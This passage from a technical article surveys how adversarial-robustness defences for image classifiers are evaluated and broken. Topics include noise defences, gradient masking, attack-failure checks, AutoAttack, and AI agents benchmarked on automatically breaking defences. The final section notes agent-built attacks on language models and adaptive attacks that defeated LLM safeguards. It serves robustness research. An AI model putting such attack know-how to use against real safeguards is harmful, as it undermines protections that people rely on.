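In their experiments, the benefit of averaging depended on the attack. With noise of 0.02 and a fixed total of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers at a time reduced Square Attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3% to 17.1%. For the attack that estimates gradients, the failure rate rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%. That attack used probes of 0.001, which are so small that averaging out the noise takes far more than ten answers, and the repeated queries left it with fewer steps.

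### What the noise costs

Qin and colleagues then tuned the probe distance and the number of averaged answers for seven attacks, with at most 10,000 queries per image. They also fine-tuned some networks on noisy images to make those networks tolerate more noise. An attacker can choose the most effective attack, so the table gives the lowest failure rate among the seven. All figures are percentages.

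| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 lowest failure rate | ImageNet clean accuracy | ImageNet lowest failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.60 | 0.0 | 74.90 | 0.0 |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.60 | 5.0 | 73.00 | 10.1 |
| Fine-tuning and noise of 0.05 | 92.40 | 37.8 | 71.15 | 14.6 |
| Adversarial training | 89.48 | 47.6 | 61.60 | 15.9 |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.40 | 73.0 | 58.15 | 38.6 |

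Noise alone gave little protection against the best attack. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.9 points, and Square Attack needed an average of 82 queries when it succeeded, compared with 77 without noise. The attack's squares change many pixels by a large amount, so their effect is easy to detect despite noise of 0.02. On CIFAR-10, noise lowered accuracy by three points and raised that average from 137 queries to 762.

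Fine-tuning made noise more useful, especially on CIFAR-10, where the lowest failure rate rose to 37.8% while accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Adding noise to adversarially trained networks gave the best protection, but lowered accuracy by another two or three points. These gains apply to attackers with 10,000 queries who average at most ten answers, and would probably shrink with a larger budget.

Noise can also disturb attacks that use only labels, because these attacks work close to the decision boundary, where noise can easily change the label. But the attacker can query the same point repeatedly and take a majority vote. If a point gets a wrong label 60% of the time, most of 101 answers will be wrong with a probability of about 98%.

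### Noise inside the network and altered scores

In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2024) added noise to the hidden features of an already trained network instead of to its input. The defender can then choose the layer, and some layers may tolerate noise with less loss of accuracy than the input does. The network's outputs still vary randomly around an average, which an attacker can recover with enough queries.

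*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that reshapes the scores without adding noise. Progress towards a wrong label looks like a step backwards, but the predicted label stays the same. As a simple illustration, suppose that whenever the correct label's lead is between 2 and 3, the defender reports 5 minus the lead. An attacker who reduces the true lead from 2.9 to 2.1 then sees the reported lead rise from 2.1 to 2.9 and undoes the change.

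Changing the reported scores by a fixed rule doesn't reduce accuracy, and averaging doesn't help an attacker because the scores aren't random. But the change doesn't remove any adversarial examples. An attacker who knows the rule in this illustration can reverse it exactly, and larger steps can also get past it. Attacks that use only labels, such as the Boundary Attack, aren't affected.

### When such noise is worth having

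Noise in the answers is most useful when the weights are secret, the attacker has no good substitute model and queries are limited. If a service allows 1,000 queries per image and an attack needs 800 pairs of queries for one rough estimate of the slope, the noise may be enough to stop the attack. Such limits are hard to enforce, though, because several cooperating users can share the queries, as Papernot and colleagues pointed out. Noise that changes with each query also helps an attacker who can resubmit an image until the network gets it wrong.

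The noise does much less against a transfer attack, because the attacker searches on another model. In the CIFAR-10 example, noise of 0.02 changed the loss by about 0.011, while the transferred change raised it by 0.19. That much noise can hide the effect of a tiny probe but can't cancel a finished adversarial example. Qin and colleagues did not test transfer attacks, arguing that attackers rarely have the target's training data. But Papernot and colleagues had shown that a transfer attack can work without that data, at least for handwritten digits.

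The 2026 tests in *Random Logit Scaling* confirmed that averaging weakens noise-based defences even when the attacker sees only outputs. If the weights are public, noise in the outputs protects even less, because the attacker can run the network privately as often as they like and average its exact gradients.

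## How to tell masked gradients from real robustness

When a defence withstands an attack, either there are few adversarial examples near the test images or the attack failed to find them. Reported robust accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two cases, and researchers have often credited a defence with robustness when the attack was too weak.

### How published defences have fared

Of the nine 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, they broke six completely and one in part. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the robustness claimed for them held up. But a defence can have usable gradients and still not be very robust. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.015, the method of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70% accuracy, while the other, which took some of its training examples from a previously trained network, kept only about 15%. Its designers had tested it with a strong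 attack and reported the low figure themselves.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and bypassed every one, although almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Most of the 13 added no robustness, and accuracy fell to that of a baseline model. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later attacks had shown to be ineffective.

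Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defences. The designers had often tested their defences with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. In seven of the 13 cases, the better attack targeted the whole defence or a close approximation of it. Five cases needed a different search method or different settings, and five needed a loss function that properly measures the attack's success.

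Even ordinary cross-entropy can give a higher loss to an image the network classifies correctly than to one that fools it. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.30 each. It classifies the image correctly, with a loss of 0.92. At a nearby point, the correct label has a probability of 0.45 and one wrong label has 0.55. The network is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that keeps the image with the highest loss would discard the one that fooled the network. The Carlini–Wagner loss avoids this by comparing the correct label's score with that of the highest-scoring wrong label.

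### What the five warning signs can establish

Each of the five warning signs is a result in the wrong order, such as FGSM, the weaker attack, doing more damage than PGD. This shows that an attack is failing, so the reported accuracy is probably too high. Finding out how robust the network is requires a better attack.

Passing the five tests for gradient masking is much weaker evidence of robustness than failing them is of masking. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) passed all five, but its apparent gain in robustness disappeared when the attacker averaged gradients over noise draws. Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that used the tests as a checklist for ruling out masking, despite Athalye and colleagues' warning against doing so.

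In the earlier example of a noisy gradient, a single draw gives the right sign for 58% of the pixels. The example shows how a masked defence can pass as robust. The table lists each attack's rise in loss as a share of the largest possible rise.

| Attack | Share of the largest rise |
|---|---|
| Random change to a CIFAR-10 image | 2% |
| FGSM, one noise draw | 16% |
| FGSM from a substitute with 60% of the signs right | 20% |
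| PGD, one noise draw per step | 47% |
| PGD, 25 noise draws per step | 94% |

Ordinary PGD, with one draw per step, beats FGSM, random search and the transfer attack. If the loss keeps the same slope, doubling ε doubles the damage, and with no limit on ε the attack always succeeds. So none of the five signs appears, even though ordinary PGD does only half the damage an attacker could do. The signs come from comparing weak attacks with one another, so they can't reveal a defence that weakens all of them.

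### Finding out why an attack failed

A more informative check is to examine what happened during the attack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues automated six such checks in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021).

| Problem | How the check detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| A noisy or rugged loss | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | EOT, or averaging over nearby points |
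| A discarded success | The final image fails, but an earlier one in the same run fooled the network | Keep the best image from the run |
| Stopping too early | The best loss so far improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | More steps, or larger ones |
| Attacking a poor stand-in | The image fools the stand-in but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
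| Getting stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

The first two checks need only a few images. Pintor and colleagues recommend running them before the full attack, because a problem found by either check would make the rest of the work useless. The first check would detect the zero gradients of defensive distillation and of some privately trained networks.

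The discarded successes came from an unnoticed programming mistake. PGD can find an image that the model mislabels and then move on to one that it labels correctly, so the last image in a run isn't always the best. The PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image regardless. Similarly, AutoAttack returned the original image if it found no adversarial example. Returning the original matters when an attacker builds examples on one model to use against another, because an image that narrowly fails on the first model might still fool the second.

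An attack that stops too early is easier to fix, by running more steps. Thermometer encoding was first tested with only seven steps of PGD, and another defence with ten. Restarting from new random points also helps. If one run has a 20% chance of finding an adversarial example, ten independent runs have an 89% chance. But neither extra steps nor restarts help if the gradient points the wrong way throughout the region. If robust accuracy stops falling as the number of steps increases, that only shows that more of the same attack won't help.

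The checks can miss problems because they depend on thresholds. The earlier rippled loss, 2x + 0.01 · sin(1000x), has a gradient with the wrong sign at about 44% of points. But where the loss is 0.5, moving x by up to 0.001 changes it by no more than about 2%, so the check for a rugged loss would not flag it. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

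### Planting an adversarial example

Another way to test an attack is to run it where an adversarial example certainly exists. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, create such a case from the defended network itself:

1. Take a test image and draw random points around it, many of them well inside the allowed region and at least one on its edge.
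2. Run the network on all these points and record the values that enter its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to give one label to the image and the inner points and another label to the edge points.
4. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly.
5. Run the original attack on the altered network.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example for the altered network, so a good attack should find one. The test repeats this for many images, and an attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of them. The earlier layers stay the same, so any rounding or other obstacle in them still hinders the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new logits to the range of the old ones, because very large logits could have been blocking the attack.

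Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defences, and 11 failed. For one defence that nobody had yet broken, the designers' attack found a planted example for only 4% of images. They traced this to a bug that let the network keep updating some of its internal statistics during the attack, which changed its behaviour. After they fixed the bug and increased PGD from 20 to 75 steps, the attack found the planted example for every image, and the defence's measured robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

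Another previously unbroken defence used a detector to reject adversarial images, but its designers' attack ignored the detector. That attack scored 26% on the ordinary test and 63% on a reversed version, where the attacker must set off the detector. An attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the network's predicted label when it should have pushed it away from the correct label. This sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The planted test can't catch that bug, because the altered network classifies every original image correctly. In the other, even random search found a planted example more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal a weak attack.

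The test can also be too hard if the planted region is so small that good attacks miss it. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a hard version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If random search does nearly as well at that point, the attack's success is weak evidence that it works well. Four attacks that had broken their targets still failed the test, which suggests that stronger attacks on those defences exist. Passing is a minimum requirement for an attack. Defences without an ordinary final layer need their own version of the test.

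### AutoAttack and its blind spots

Most researchers now start with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one with cross-entropy as its loss and the other with the difference of logits ratio. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the network misclassify it. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

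An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose that, of 100 images, one attack fails on images 1 to 50 and another fails on images 11 to 60. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they give 40%, because both fail only on images 11 to 50. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* adds that some classifiers make particular attacks fail badly, while at least one of the others works. Zimmermann and colleagues tested one such defence and found that its accuracy was 32.32% under its designers' PGD, 8.16% under PGD with automatic step sizes and 0.71% under FAB.

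The first large test of AutoAttack covered more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the model's designers had obtained, often by more than ten percentage points, according to *AUTO-ART*, a review and testing tool (Talluri, 2026).

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved against each. It had more than 120 models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leading CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 survey has 75.28% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. If a new defence reaches 90% without adversarial training, it is more likely that the attack used to test it failed than that robustness improved by 15 points.

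AutoAttack is less reliable for unusual defences. Three of its four attacks use gradients, so if a rounding step blocks the gradient, only Square Attack still works properly. Against a randomised defence, the standard version computes each gradient from a single noise draw. A separate version for randomised models averages several draws, but the calculation for DIGN suggested that a fixed number may be far too small. *DiffBreak* showed that results for diffusion purifiers depend on whether the software computes the gradient correctly.

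Even for ordinary networks, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Talluri reports that the attack from *Imbalanced Gradients*, which splits the loss into two parts, was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

The bound also applies only to the norm and perturbation size used in the test. Talluri describes an experiment with nine kinds of attack, at 20 strengths, on 16 models. The models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging kind of attack. A network with good gradients and a high leaderboard rank can therefore still be vulnerable to changes that the leaderboard doesn't cover.

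### Taking the defence away

Many defences are combined with adversarial training, which makes a network more robust on its own. To find out what the defence adds, researchers need to train the same network in the same way but without the defence, then attack both versions as strongly as they can.

This comparison showed that combining adversarial training with either PNI or thermometer encoding left networks less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with many such combinations. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier neither reduced nor improved its robustness.

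The comparison is fair only if the attack on each version suits that version. If ordinary PGD is nearly the best attack on the plain network but a poor one on the defended network, the defence will seem to help, as PNI did.

### Two recent cases for suspicion

Adversarial training has generally passed these checks, but some forms of it can mask gradients too. TRADES, a widely used variant, trains on the ordinary loss for the clean image plus β times the largest difference between the network's predictions for that image and for an altered version of it. According to Talluri, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES can mask gradients with certain combinations of β, batch size and learning rate, which makes the resulting networks look more robust than they are.

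Li and colleagues diagnosed the problem with a measure called the first-order stationarity condition. For an ℓ∞ attack it is

ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g

where g is the gradient at the altered image and δ is the change made so far. The first term is the largest rise in loss that the current slope could give from the original image, and the second is the share of it that the present change already has. The difference is zero when every pixel has moved as far as it can in the right direction. A large value means that the attack stopped before it had used up the available slope.

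However, the measure is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it can't detect the masking that defensive distillation causes. Talluri's tool uses the measure to screen models before an attack, and 92% of the configurations it flagged reportedly had masked gradients. That figure doesn't account for masked models the tool missed. Li and colleagues proposed adding Gaussian noise to the training images to remedy gradient masking in TRADES.

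Some older kinds of model also appear surprisingly robust. A kernel machine compares a new input with every training example and adds up the weighted similarities:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where K is the similarity function and training sets the weights αᵢ. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found that such models were consistently more robust than neural networks when neither had adversarial training. The difference was as large as 40 points with several labels and 70 points with two. On Fashion-MNIST, one kernel machine even needed a larger change to fool it on the median image than an adversarially trained neural network did.

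A gain this large without any robust training needs a check for masking, and kernel machines could plausibly mask gradients. A common choice of K is exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). If σ = 1 and the nearest training image is at a distance of 10, the similarity is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², and its gradient is almost as small. Yadav and colleagues also cite earlier work in which less smooth kernels held up better against gradient attacks, but masking could explain that result as easily as robustness could.

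They therefore ran the gradient-free attack SPSA alongside white-box PGD with automatic step sizes. Better results from SPSA than from PGD suggest masking. The opposite result is less conclusive, because SPSA is also weak when the outputs barely change.

### Scores that need no attack

Some researchers want to evaluate models without attacks, partly because attacks take so long to run. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on a data-centre graphics card to test one large vision transformer on 1,000 images. The paper's alternative, structural gradient alignment, ranked 14 models in about 18 seconds using ten unlabelled images.

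The method relies on the fact that robust networks' input gradients tend to follow the outlines of objects. It computes one input gradient for each image, reduces the image and the gradient to black-and-white edge maps, and measures how well the maps match. Wang and colleagues tested this on 38 models, including some that combine vision and language. The score ranked pairs of comparable models in the same order as attack-based tests 83.72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that rate, a ranking of 14 models would have about 15 of its 91 pairs in the wrong order.

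The score can't replace an attack for testing whether a particular defence masks its gradients. It ranks models but doesn't estimate their robust accuracy, and Wang and colleagues say that its theoretical link to robustness remains open. They also evaluated it by comparing its rankings with those from PGD and AutoAttack. If a masked model wrongly appeared robust under both those attacks and the score, the result would count as agreement.

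Earlier work also suggests that a gradient's match with object edges is only part of robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got a much more robust network by penalising the gradient's size than by training the gradient to match edges.

Other geometric measures separate models less well. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small Fashion-MNIST networks, using 3,000 correctly classified images per network. Two adversarially trained networks had very different robust accuracies, but during the attack their average loss rose similarly and their gradients were about as steady in direction. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the networks better, as expected, since it directly measures when the attack succeeds. The experiment was small, but it is a reason not to treat smooth, steady gradients as proof of robustness.

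A third approach, the robustness diagnostic index, measures how well a network separates the classes in its internal features. According to Talluri, it is about 30 times faster than PGD, and its rankings agreed with AutoAttack's for roughly nine in ten pairs of models. But its developers validated it only on convolutional networks. The index could help researchers choose which models to attack first.

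### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. AI agents can now do some of that analysis, and the AutoAdvExBench benchmark measures how often they succeed. An agent receives a defence's code and has to alter images within a fixed perturbation size. It succeeds if the defence is less than half as accurate on the altered images as on the originals.

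The benchmark includes 51 real implementations of defences from 46 papers, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. Its creators selected 211 papers with public code but couldn't get most of the programs to run, so many published robustness claims are hard to check.

The best agent in the first version, from March 2025, broke 11 of the 51 real defences, or 21%. In the July version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that the strongest single model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the simplified ones. All the agents together broke 37% and 87%, respectively.

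The unbroken defences aren't necessarily robust. In the first version, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that the library didn't have. Masked gradients were another common obstacle. The best agent obtained a differentiable version of only 22 of the 51 defences, and it never found a way to correct a gradient that pointed in a useless direction.

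Newer agents would probably do better, since models have improved greatly since mid-2025. In 2026, *Claudini* used AI agents to develop attacks on language models that outperformed existing methods. Defences for language models have a record much like that of image defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 of them with adaptive attacks, most of which succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero.
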